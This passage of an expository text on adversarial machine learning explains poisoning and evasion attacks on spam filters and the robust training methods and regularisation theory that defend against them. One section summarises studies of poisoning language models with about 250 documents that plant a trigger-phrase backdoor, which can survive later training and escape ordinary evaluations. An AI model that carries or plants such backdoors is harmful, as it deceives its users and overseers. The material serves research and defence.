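In the 2010 tests, this removed every dictionary message, and the filter again delivered 95% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, it wrongly discarded about 3% of the training mail. The share of legitimate mail delivered fell from 97% to 95%, but the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

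The defence mostly failed against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, the defence discarded only 25% of the attack messages, and 21% of the targets got through, compared with none without the defence. Its test measures harm to mail that has already arrived, so it can miss an attack on a future email.

It also made training about 100 times slower. Barreno and colleagues add that it might reject a new type of spam for looking too different from the old. That would be a serious drawback, since the reason to retrain is to learn about new spam.

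The second defence moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so a higher threshold might still separate the two. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never blocked legitimate mail as spam, but even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", which the user would have had to sort by hand.

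### A classification of attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), from the same research group, had proposed a way to classify such attacks, which the group expanded in 2010. "Causative" attacks influence the training data, while "exploratory" ones only exploit the finished filter, which is roughly the difference between poisoning and evasion. An "integrity" attack gets spam through, and an "availability" attack usually blocks legitimate mail, though the 2006 version defined it as causing so many errors of either kind that the system becomes unusable. Attacks also range from targeted, aimed at one message, to indiscriminate.

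| | Spam gets through | Legitimate mail is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, indiscriminate | Graham-Cumming's one-word spams | Stern and colleagues; dictionary attack |
| Poisoning, targeted | Training the filter to accept one planned spam | Focused attack; Guillion and Graham-Cumming |
| Evasion, indiscriminate | Good words added to any spam | Flooding many inboxes with replies |
| Evasion, targeted | Good words added to one spam; Lowd and Meek's search for the cheapest disguise | Flooding one inbox with replies |

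Barreno and colleagues themselves classified the SpamBayes attacks, the work of Lowd and Meek, and that of Wittel and Wu. The other studies fit their definitions.

Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message with the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order can't tell them apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will deliver the advertisement too. An attacker can also flood an inbox by sending spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that the victim gets all the error messages and angry replies. Barreno and colleagues knew of few attacks that block mail by exploiting a learning system without touching its training data, and suspected that attackers have easier ways to block mail.

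Retraining helps against evasion, but Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a system that learns continuously may be easier to poison, and that gradual poisoning may be hard to detect.

How much poison does an attacker need? Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 for attackers who have complete control over part of the training data. In general, no learning method can guarantee an error rate of at most ε if the attacker's share is at least

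ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data.

### Poisoned documents in language models

A share of 1% would be an enormous amount of text for a large language model, which first trains on billions or trillions of words from the web. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that some attacks need only a fixed number of documents. They gave models a backdoor, which made them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

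The SpamBayes formula suggests part of the explanation. An everyday word also occurs in legitimate mail, so an attacker needs more messages to change its score as the filter trains on more mail. A nonsense word occurs only in the attacker's messages, so with x = 0.5 and s = 1, ten spams give it a score of 0.95 whether the filter has trained on a thousand messages or a million. A backdoor phrase is like the nonsense word, because the clean text has no examples of it to offset what the model learns.

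The share of training data that is corrupted does affect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though further training on clean text did weaken a similar backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors could survive clean later training, especially in larger models, and that some effect remained even when only 0.0005% of the original training data was poisoned. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*,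 found the opposite trend for a preference between two brands, which later training weakened more in larger models. That preference may have been easier to remove because clean text also discusses brands, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Attackers also have to get their text into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant text on web pages would succeed, because most pages don't accept comments and developers filter what they collect. At rates like this, planting 250 documents would take between 100,000 and a million attempts. Graham-Cumming considered a comparable number of messages, 341,700, impractical for an attack that got 101 spams into one person's inbox, but a poisoned model could have millions of users.

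Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. The focused attack got past Reject On Negative Impact for much the same reason.

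## Training against the deletion of the most useful words

Retraining deals with each attack only after spammers have used it. Developers can instead train a filter once so that it still works after the most damaging change a spammer could make, within some limit. The developers have to predict only how many words a spammer can change, not which words those will be or how much each change would hurt the spammer.

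In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) designed a filter to withstand attacks that remove evidence. In their model, an opponent can set as many as K features of each message to zero. A spammer can do this to "refinance" by omitting or misspelling the word. Evidence can also disappear without an attacker, since a word like "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam in the training mail but never occur in later mail.

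### The loss after the worst deletion

The starting point is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Call y × wⱼ × xⱼ the contribution of word j. It is positive if the word pushes the message towards the correct side of the threshold, and deleting the word subtracts it from y × score. The opponent therefore does the most damage by deleting the K words with the largest contributions:

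worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

Here s is the sum of the K largest contributions. The table shows the toy filter's losses with K = 1.

| Message | Score | Ordinary loss | Word deleted | New score | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance cheap click (spam) | 5.4 | 0 | refinance | 2.6 | 0 |
| Refinance Monday (spam) | 2.3 | 0 | refinance | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Seminar click (legitimate) | −1.4 | 0 | seminar | 1.1 | 2.1 |

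The toy filter classifies all three messages correctly by a comfortable margin, but its classifications of the second and third depend on a single word. Training on the worst-case loss would reduce that dependence by changing the weights.

Training against deletion works by spreading weight over several words. Suppose a spam message contains "refinance" and "cheap", whose weights add up to 4.3. If the weights are 4.0 and 0.3, an opponent can reduce the score to 0.3 by deleting the word with the larger weight. With the toy filter's weights of 2.8 and 1.5, the score after a deletion is 1.5, and with equal weights it is 2.15.

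The opponent also deletes words from legitimate mail. This assumption is pessimistic because honest senders don't disguise their words, but a real invitation may still lack the word "seminar".

### From two problems to one

Training now involves two nested problems. The filter looks for the weights with the lowest loss, but the loss depends on the opponent's search for the most damaging deletions. Globerson and Roweis combined the two using duality, which replaces a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem that has the same answer. For a message whose words have contributions cⱼ,

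s = the minimum of K × z + Σ vⱼ, subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ

The variable z can be read as a threshold for every word, and vⱼ as the amount by which word j's contribution exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. The total is K times z plus these excesses. In "Refinance cheap click", the contributions are 2.8, 1.5 and 1.1. With K = 1 and a threshold of 2.8, no word exceeds the threshold and the total is 2.8. With a threshold of 2, "refinance" exceeds it by 0.8, so the total is again 2.8. With a threshold of 1, the excesses are 1.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the total is 3.4. No threshold gives a total below 2.8, which is exactly the most the opponent can remove with one deletion.

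Any valid set of prices and surcharges gives at least the true damage, so the computer can choose them together with the weights:

minimise ½ Σ wⱼ² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y × score + K × z + Σ vⱼ)

The second sum runs over the training messages, each with its own z and vⱼ, and C sets the balance between low losses and small weights. This is a quadratic programme, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Standard software can solve it without simulating the opponent.

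The drawback is the size of the optimization problem, which needs an extra variable for every word in every training message. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about 1,000 messages and 1,000 features.

They also considered an opponent who has to delete the same K features from all messages. This is less pessimistic but harder to compute, because the opponent's best choice now depends on all the messages at once. Trying every possible set of K features works only for small problems, since with 57 features and K = 10 there are about 43 billion sets.

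### Tests with random deletions

Globerson and Roweis ran an artificial test with 20 features, one of which was much more informative than the others. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, the error rate of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while their filter's error rate with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

They then used two collections of real email. SpamBase has 4,601 emails described by 57 features, and the other collection had 5,000 emails described by 185 features, all from one author's mailbox. About 40% of each was spam. They trained on only 50 messages, tuned the settings on 200 and tested on 300. They deleted up to 50 features from the test messages.

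On SpamBase, the robust filter made fewer errors than the support vector machine even with no deletions. On the personal mail, it did better with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters were about as accurate as one that labels every message legitimate.

This is weak evidence about spammers. The deletions in these tests were random, whereas a spammer would choose the most incriminating words. The training sets were also tiny, and a support vector machine with 185 features and 50 examples can easily learn chance patterns. Globerson and Roweis suggested this as one reason for their filter's advantage on unaltered mail. They also chose K separately for each number of deletions, using mail with the same number of deletions, so the filter was tuned to the strength of the attack.

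### Words of unequal value

Dekel and Shamir's *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (2008) gives each feature a value vⱼ, which can represent its importance or the cost of obtaining it. The opponent may delete any set of features with a total value of at most N. A designer who knows that some features are hard to tamper with can give them high values.

Let P be the total value of all features minus N, the least that can survive an attack. For every allowed deletion, the filter should satisfy

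y × score from the surviving features ≥ (value of the surviving features) / P

Training minimises the average shortfall from this requirement. A message that has lost its N most useful words must still clear the threshold by 1, and an undamaged message must clear it by more, so training also prepares the filter for weaker attacks.

Written out in full, this gives a linear programme with far too many constraints. With 500 words of value 1 and N = 10, there are more than 10²⁰ per training message. Using duality again reduces the size to a multiple of the number of messages times the number of features. The smaller programme is exact if every value is 0 or 1, and a close approximation otherwise.

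Dekel and Shamir also proved a bound on the filter's risk, which here means the probability that some allowed deletion gets a new message misclassified. In the version given by Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, a longer paper on the same methods, the bound is

risk ≤ ℓ + √(2ℓβ / (m − 1)) + 2β / (m − 1)

β = ln(m/δ) + Σ ln max(1, 4 × P × cap / (κ × vⱼ))

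Here m is the number of training messages, and "cap" is the largest weight the filter may use in either direction. The designer picks a number κ above 0, and ℓ is the share of training messages that an allowed deletion can bring below κ times the required score. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if new messages, before any deletions, come from the same source as the training mail.

Suppose there are 57 features of value 1, N = 5, and the cap and κ are both 1. If all 4,601 training messages meet the requirement, the risk is at most about 14%, with 95% confidence. With 50 messages, the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless. Because β contains a term for each feature, a filter with more features usually needs more training mail.

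### Why sparse weights are easier to defeat

Besides supporting the proof, Dekel and Shamir's cap on the largest weight makes the filter draw on many features. A support vector machine limits the sum of the squared weights, which still lets it rely heavily on one feature. Some methods limit the sum of the absolute weights, which makes many weights exactly zero. These sparse filters are popular, but they leave an attacker with only a few words to remove. Li and Vorobeychik later reported a similar problem with discarding features before training.

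Dekel and Shamir showed the danger with artificial data. They created 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped about a fifth of the labels at random, and then added two features that copied the label. When they removed one copy from the test examples, neither the support vector machine nor their filter made any mistakes. When they removed both, the support vector machine's error rate rose to 47.7%, barely better than guessing, while their filter's was 22%, close to the best possible.

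The results on real data were more mixed. In tests like those of Globerson and Roweis, with 50 training examples and random deletions, the capped filter clearly beat both earlier methods on SpamBase and on handwritten digits. Dekel and Shamir also simulated an attacker who deletes each message's most useful features first, and the capped filter again beat the support vector machine. When the features had equal values, they tested only up to about six such deletions on SpamBase, compared with 50 random ones.

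Dekel and colleagues then tested their capped filter and a faster version of the 2006 filter against the deliberate attacker. Both beat the support vector machine on SpamBase, with no clear difference between them. On digits, the capped filter did better than the other two. They attributed this to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels provide much the same information, so a filter can use some when it loses others, while the 57 features of SpamBase overlap less.

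They did not expect robust training to stop spammers permanently. A robust filter lasts longer and gives the designer more time to respond, but once spammers have made enough features permanently useless, the designer needs new features and a new filter.

### A cheaper way to even out the weights

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, pursued the same aim without modelling an opponent. One of their methods trains several linear filters, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. Filters trained without "refinance" give more weight to words like "cheap" and "click", which raises the weights of those words in the average. The average is itself a single linear filter, so scoring a message takes no longer.

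In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested essentially this method on a public email collection from 2007. They trained on 20,000 messages, with 20,000 words as features, and tested on the next 20,000 messages. They also tried bagging, which trains each filter on a random sample of the messages rather than of the features.

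They measured how evenly each filter spread its weights on a scale from 0, where one word has all the weight, to 1, where all weights are the same size. The toy filter would score 0.68.

| Method | Maximum entropy filter | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 0.309 | 0.233 |
| Average of 20 filters, each with half the words | 0.341 | 0.248 |
| Average of 20 filters, each with samples half the size of the training set | 0.346 | 0.265 |

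The simulated attacker knew all the weights and went through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, hiding words that indicated spam and adding words that indicated legitimate mail. Bagging made both the maximum entropy filter and the support vector machine more robust. Kolcz and Teo's method helped the maximum entropy filter slightly, but only when the method averaged more than five filters. It never helped the support vector machine, even when it made the weights slightly more uniform.

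Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered mail, but the gains were modest. For both single and averaged maximum entropy filters, changing fewer than 20 words cut a measure of detection at low false positive rates by about a fifth. An attacker who knew the weights less accurately had to change more than 60.

People sometimes even out weights by hand. According to Biggio and colleagues, SpamAssassin's developers adjust the trained weights because they don't consider them reliable enough.

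### Training on known disguises

A designer can anticipate other changes besides deletion. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues generalised the worst-case loss to any set of changes that leave a message's true class the same, such as turning "Viagra" into "V1agra". The set needs limits, because changing a few letters can also turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

Their method needs only a procedure that finds the most damaging change to a message under the current weights. It adds the changed message to the training problem, adjusts the weights, and repeats until no change does significantly more damage than those already included. This avoids the quadratic programme, which would have needed about 828 million variables for their spam test, with its 4,000 training emails and 206,908 features.

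In the test, Teo and colleagues compared deletion with a broader set of changes, in which the opponent multiplies some word counts by a factor between 0.5 and 8. Suppose the toy filter counted repetitions and received "Refinance cheap click Monday", which scores 4.9. Halving the count of "refinance" would lower the score by 1.4, but multiplying the count of "Monday" by 8 would lower it by 3.5, so training that allows the opponent one change should guard against the second.

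| Training method | Accuracy on 7,500 test emails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% |
| Up to 14 deleted words | 81.73% |
| Up to 10 rescaled word counts | 83.71% |

These improvements are large, and the tests used much more data than those in 2006, but even the best version misclassified about one email in six. Teo and colleagues did not alter the test mail, so the results show that preparing for the worst case can also help with ordinary differences between training and test mail. The results do not measure resistance to an attacker who knows the filter.

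### Protection against added words

None of the training methods based on deletion directly prepares a filter for good word attacks, because the simulated opponent can remove a word such as "seminar" from a message but can't add it. The rescaling of Teo and colleagues has the same gap. It multiplies word counts, so it can turn one "Monday" into eight but can't add an innocent word that the spam doesn't already contain.

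Deletion training may still help indirectly, because the opponent also removes innocent words from legitimate mail. Suppose seminar invitations always contain both "seminar" and "thesis", and the two words' weights add up to −4.5. Training against one deletion will favor weights of −2.25 each over weights of −4 and −0.5. A spammer who adds one word then lowers the score by 2.25 instead of 4. But a spammer who adds both still lowers it by 4.5, so the protection depends on how many words the spammer adds.

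The cap used by Dekel and Shamir gives a more definite guarantee. If features record only whether a word occurs, adding or deleting a word changes the score by at most the cap, so evading the filter takes at least

gap / cap

changes of either kind. A cap would rule out the extreme weights that made Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter so easy to evade.

But a low cap also shrinks the gap. If the toy filter's designer cut every weight to between −1 and 1, "Refinance cheap click" would score 3 and the spammer would still need three innocent words. The cap helps only when a message contains many incriminating words. A message with ten of them, each with a weight of 1, would need at least ten innocent ones.

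Spreading weight evenly across words also helps against added words, for the same reason, and Biggio and colleagues included added words in their attack. But none of these methods can stop a spammer who adds words without limit. A spammer can remove only the incriminating words a message contains, but can choose from thousands of innocent words to add.

### Worst-case or random deletion

A filter can also train on random deletions instead of the worst ones. Deleting one word at random from "Refinance cheap click" lowers the score by 1.8 on average, compared with 2.8 for the worst deletion. Dropout, a common technique for training neural networks, applies the same idea by randomly switching off parts of the network.

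van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, calculated the average loss over all possible random deletions, so that the computer doesn't have to generate them. Suppose training deletes each feature with probability q and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − q), which keeps the average score the same. For a squared loss, the average is

(score − y)² + [q / (1 − q)] × Σ (wⱼxⱼ)²

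The second term penalises large weights, an example of a general link between robustness and regularisation. It too favours spreading the evidence across words. The squared contributions in "Refinance cheap click" add up to 11.3, but if each word contributed 1.8, they would add up to only 9.7 with the same total score.

van der Maaten and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels. With half the pixels gone, it reduced the error of a maximum entropy classifier by 60%, and this version beat the method of Globerson and Roweis at every level of deletion. They concluded that training for the average case is better in this setting, and criticised worst-case training as costly and aimed at a situation that is very unlikely in practice.

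That criticism is fair for failing sensors, but less so for spam. Suppose a filter recognises mortgage spam only by the word "refinance". If one word in ten disappears at random, the filter misses a tenth of that spam, but spammers who know which word matters will disguise it every time, and the filter will miss all of it. Van der Maaten and colleagues did not test a deliberate attacker, and their digit test favoured their own method because it used the kind of deletion they had trained for.

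Real spammers usually know something about the weights but not everything, so the best training probably lies between preparing for random deletions and preparing for the most harmful ones. A designer using worst-case training can allow for this by choosing a smaller K, the number of deletions to train against. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from images of the digits 4 and 7, performance improved only up to K = 25, because 25 well-chosen deletions can do as much harm as a larger number of random ones.

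## Margins, regularisation and robust optimisation

Training a spam filter to withstand deleted words discourages it from relying on only a few words. The penalty on large weights in an ordinary support vector machine has a similar effect because it also protects the filter against changed messages. The form of the penalty determines which changes it protects against.

### The smallest change that reaches the boundary

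A linear filter's boundary consists of the messages that score exactly at the threshold. Suppose for now that features can take any value, and that a spammer changes feature i by δᵢ. The score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ, so to reach the boundary the spammer needs changes with

−Σ wᵢδᵢ = gap

Many changes satisfy this equation, and which one is smallest depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change.

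The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features. Under this norm, as in Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features, the spammer does best to change only one word. Here that word is "refinance", and each unit of change to it lowers the score by 2.8. For "Refinance cheap click" to get past the filter, its score must fall by 5.4, which takes a change of 5.4 / 2.8, or about 1.93.

Another norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under this norm, the spammer lowers the score most for a given length by changing every word in proportion to its weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length 1 can lower the score by at most the Euclidean length of the weights. The toy filter's squared weights add up to 22.8, so their length is 4.78, and the smallest change that closes the gap of 5.4 has a length of 5.4 / 4.78, or about 1.13. This change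 reduces "refinance" by 0.66, raises "seminar" by 0.59 and changes the other five words by less.

Both calculations divide the gap by the most that a change of size 1 can lower the score. Mathematicians call this number the dual norm of the weights, so the general rule is

smallest change = gap / dual norm of the weights

The table applies the rule to "Refinance cheap click", ignoring the signs of all weights and changes.

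| Size of a change | Dual norm of the weights | Toy filter | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | Largest weight | 2.8 | 1.93 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 4.78 | 1.13 |
| Largest single change | Sum of all weights | 11.4 | 0.47 |

*Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (2025) defines an example's margin as the smallest change to its features that causes a misclassification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for a linear classifier, this margin equals the largest disturbance the classifier can tolerate on that example. A wide margin is therefore the same as robustness to changed features, provided both are measured with the same norm.

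### Wide margins as room for disturbance

The hard-margin support vector machine is the version for training mail that a linear filter can separate without errors. Multiplying the weights and the constant by the same positive number changes no decision, so one can choose the scale at which the training message nearest the boundary has y × score = 1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. The machine makes this distance as large as possible by making the weights as small as possible:

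minimise ½ Σ wᵢ², subject to y × score ≥ 1 for every training message

The support vector machine picks the linear boundary that is farthest from the nearest training message. The resulting filter still classifies every training message correctly after a disturbance smaller than that distance in any direction, and no other linear filter can do this for disturbances as large.

Suppose the training mail consists of the spam "Refinance cheap" and an empty legitimate message. A filter with a weight of 2 on "refinance", 0 on "cheap" and a constant of −1 gives them scores of 1 and −1, and both messages lie 0.5 from the boundary. A weight of 1 on each word gives the same scores but shortens the weight vector from 2 to 1.41, which increases the distance to 0.71. The support vector machine therefore divides the weight equally between the two words.

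### The loss after the worst disturbance

When some training messages are on the wrong side, training has to weigh their losses against each other. Suppose an opponent may move each message by at most c. The worst move lowers y × score by c times the dual norm, so

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + c × dual norm of the weights)

Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, give a short proof for Euclidean length. The hinge loss never falls when y × score falls, so the opponent should simply lower y × score as far as possible, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the amount. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives the formula for other norms too, along with a version for the logistic loss of a maximum entropy filter:

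worst-case logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−y × score + c × dual norm))

The hinge loss formula resembles the one for deleted words, but here the opponent can lower y × score by the same amount for every message, whereas the damage from deletion depends on which words a message contains.

The added term differs slightly from a penalty on large weights because it is inside the hinge loss, so it has no effect on a message that is far enough on the correct side. For separable mail it may change nothing important. If every message can move by the same Euclidean distance c, and c is smaller than the margin, the hard-margin machine still produces the same boundary, because that boundary already has the largest margin.

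### Robust classifiers before the link

Choosing the weights with the lowest worst-case loss is an example of robust optimisation, which looks for the decision that does best under the worst disturbance in a stated set, called the uncertainty set. Here that set contains every way of moving each message by at most c. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the basic trade-off in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, which is that the more uncertainty one prepares for, the worse the decision becomes if the disturbance never happens.

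Researchers applied robust optimisation to classification several years before anyone showed its exact connection to the penalty in a support vector machine. In a 2002 talk, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui discussed support vector machines together with robust linear programming. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that only the mean and covariance of each class are known, and minimised the worst-case misclassification rate over all distributions with those means and covariances.

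A standard inequality shows why so little information can be enough. If a class's average score lies k standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, at most 1/(1 + k²) of that class can be on the wrong side. If k = 2 for spam, the filter misses at most a fifth of it, whatever the distribution of scores.

Other early work dealt with uncertain or missing measurements. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* cites a 2003 report by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis on robust classification with interval data, which give only a range for each measurement. In *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004) replaced each training example with a probability distribution over its possible values. Their method did better than filling in the missing values directly. In *Second Order Cone Programming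 Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006) developed versions that need only the distribution's means and covariances, whatever its shape.

In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) noted that nearly all such methods, including that of Globerson and Roweis, added robustness to a classifier that already had a penalty on large weights. Researchers knew in general terms that robustness and regularisation were related, but as far as Xu and colleagues knew, nobody had established an explicit link for classification.

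### One budget for the whole training set

Xu and colleagues gave the opponent a single budget c to divide among all the training messages. The opponent can move one message a long way or many messages a little, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than c. If no linear filter can separate the training mail, then for any weights

highest total loss = ordinary total loss + c × dual norm of the weights

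A robust filter with no penalty on its weights minimises the left side, and a support vector machine with a penalty on its weights minimises the right side. The two sides are equal for every choice of weights, so the same weights minimise both.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the opponent can't raise the total loss by more than the right side allows. Moving a message by some amount lowers its y × score by at most that amount times the dual norm, and its hinge loss rises by no more than that drop. The amounts add up to at most c across all messages, so the total loss rises by at most c times the dual norm.

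Second, the opponent can do exactly that much damage by using the whole budget on one message that is on the boundary or on the wrong side of it. At least one such message exists because the mail isn't separable. Its loss is already positive, so any further fall in y × score raises the loss by the same amount.

A standard support vector machine penalises half the squared length of the weight vector instead of the length itself. Both penalties give the same range of filters, because each strength of one corresponds to some strength of the other.

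The table shows the toy filter's losses on four training messages, with changes measured by Euclidean length. A budget of 0.5 can lower y × score by 0.5 × 4.78, or about 2.4. The filter misclassifies the last message, so the equation holds for its weights.

| Message | Ordinary loss | One shared budget of 0.5 | A budget of 0.5 for each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance cheap click (spam) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
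| Refinance Monday (spam) | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Seminar click (legitimate) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cheap click Monday (legitimate) | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 3.1 | 5.5 | 8.6 |

### Why separate budgets are more pessimistic

An opponent with a shared budget uses all of it on the last message, while one with separate budgets can also push two correctly classified messages towards or across the boundary. For m training messages, separate budgets of c each allow a total disturbance of mc, so the corresponding penalty can be up to m times as strong.

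Xu and colleagues considered robust classifiers with a separate budget for each message overly conservative, because such classifiers guard against noise that pushes every message in its worst direction at the same time. They thought this explained why a standard regularised classifier often does better against ordinary noise.

The objection is weaker for spam, because spammers do disguise many messages at once, each in the direction that helps most. A separate budget for each spam message therefore describes their behaviour better than a shared budget.

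Ordinary regularisation also corresponds to a small attack budget. Suppose the toy filter's weights had come from a support vector machine that minimises the total hinge loss plus half the sum of squared weights. The equivalent budget, shared across the whole training set, would be the length of the weight vector, 4.78. That is enough to add or remove one word in each of four messages, even if the training set contains 10,000. The theorem shows how the form of the penalty relates to the form of the attack, but the budget is too small to suggest that a standard support vector machine is safe from spammers.

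The exact result also requires that the mail isn't separable. If it is separable and the weights are large enough, an opponent with a small budget may be unable to cause any loss. The ordinary loss plus the penalty is then still an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but no longer equal to it. A filter with more features than training messages can often separate them, so the exact result may not apply to a filter with a large vocabulary and little training mail.

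A similar result holds for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), guarding against a separate disturbance of each feature's values across the data leads to a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. With squared errors, this is essentially the lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to zero. Features with larger possible disturbances get heavier penalties, so the method relies less on unreliable measurements.

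### From training mail to future mail

The theorem is about changes to training messages, but a spammer changes messages that the filter hasn't seen. Xu and colleagues bridged this difference by treating each new message as a disturbed copy of an old one. They paired new messages with training messages of the same class that lie within a Euclidean distance c, using each message only once. With equally many new and training messages, this gives

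error on new mail ≤ share without a partner + c × length of the weights + average hinge loss in training

If new and old mail come from the same source, the share of messages without a partner shrinks to zero as the two sets grow. Xu and colleagues used this to prove that many kinds of support vector machine approach the lowest possible error rate if the penalty weakens slowly enough as the training set grows. Earlier proofs relied on limits on the classifier's complexity or on its stability when one training example is removed. Xu and colleagues concluded that a classifier works on new data because it is robust to small disturbances.

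The bound gives no useful guarantee against padding, however. Adding three words moves a message by √3, or about 1.73. With c that large, the middle term for the toy filter is 8.3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Xu and colleagues extended the theorem to support vector machines that use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are. The kernel defines a new set of features in which the machine is linear, and the theorem applies to disturbances of those features. This helps only if a small change to a message also changes the features only slightly. As a counterexample, they gave a kernel that equals 1 for identical messages and 0 for any others. The resulting filter can fit its training mail almost perfectly, but it gives every new message the same label, so its error rate stays at 50% however much training mail it gets.

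They also suggested estimating the disturbance from data. One can split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and use the differences to choose the norm and strength of the penalty. A spam filter's designer could compare older and newer spam in the same way, which would capture some of the changes spammers have made.

### Matching the penalty to the spammer

If a spammer can change only a limited number of words, the limit applies to the sum of the changes. The dual norm is then the largest absolute weight, so the filter should penalise or cap that weight, as Dekel and colleagues did for other reasons. The usual Euclidean penalty corresponds to an opponent who changes many words by small fractions, which is impossible in a real email.

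If "refinance", "cheap" and "click" each had a weight of 1.8 and no innocent word had a stronger weight, "Refinance cheap click" would still score 5.4, but the smallest summed change that gets it delivered would rise from 1.93 to 3.

The rule also covers words that are not equally hard to change. If aᵢ measures how hard it is to change word i by one unit, the dual norm is the largest value of |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Lowd and Meek used the same ratio to find the best feature for a spammer to change. A designer should therefore allow a large weight only on a word that is hard for spammers to change.

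The rule helps explain why Best-N needed far fewer words against Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter than against naive Bayes. Relative to the median gap, the maximum entropy filter's largest weight was almost five times that of naive Bayes, so the smallest summed change for the median spam was about 1.6 instead of 7.5. Best-N needed more words than that against both filters because only a few words have weights close to the largest.

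Lowd and Meek tried to fix this with a heavier penalty. They had trained the maximum entropy filter with a Gaussian prior, the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero, which adds

Σ wᵢ² / (2σ²)

to the training objective. Reducing the variance σ² from 0.1 to 0.01 made the penalty ten times as heavy. Each good word attack then took 60% to 100% more words, and up to three times as many queries. For the best attack, this means about 14 to 18 words instead of 9, which is still far fewer than the 29 for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that a still smaller variance might make the filter more robust but would make it less accurate on unaltered mail.

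A Gaussian prior penalises the squared Euclidean length of the weight vector, which was the wrong kind of penalty against an attacker whose effort is measured by the number of words added. A few words can still keep large weights if they help enough with the training mail, and Best-N is designed to find those words. Lowd and Meek did not test a cap on the largest weight.

### Testing the match

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, compared the penalties directly. They trained support vector machines that all used the hinge loss but had different penalties:

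- the usual squared Euclidean length
- the largest weight
- the sum of the absolute weights
- the elastic net, which combines the sum of the absolute weights with the squared length
- a new "octagonal" penalty, which combines the sum of the absolute weights with the largest weight

For spam, they used the public TREC 2007 collection and the 200 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail. They trained each filter on 500 messages, tested it on another 500, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or remove a limited number of words. They ran a similar test on PDF files with malicious code, where the features were counts of 114 keywords. That attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file.

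In both tests, the filter trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly, as the theory predicts. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable protection with far fewer nonzero weights, which is useful on devices with little memory or processing power.

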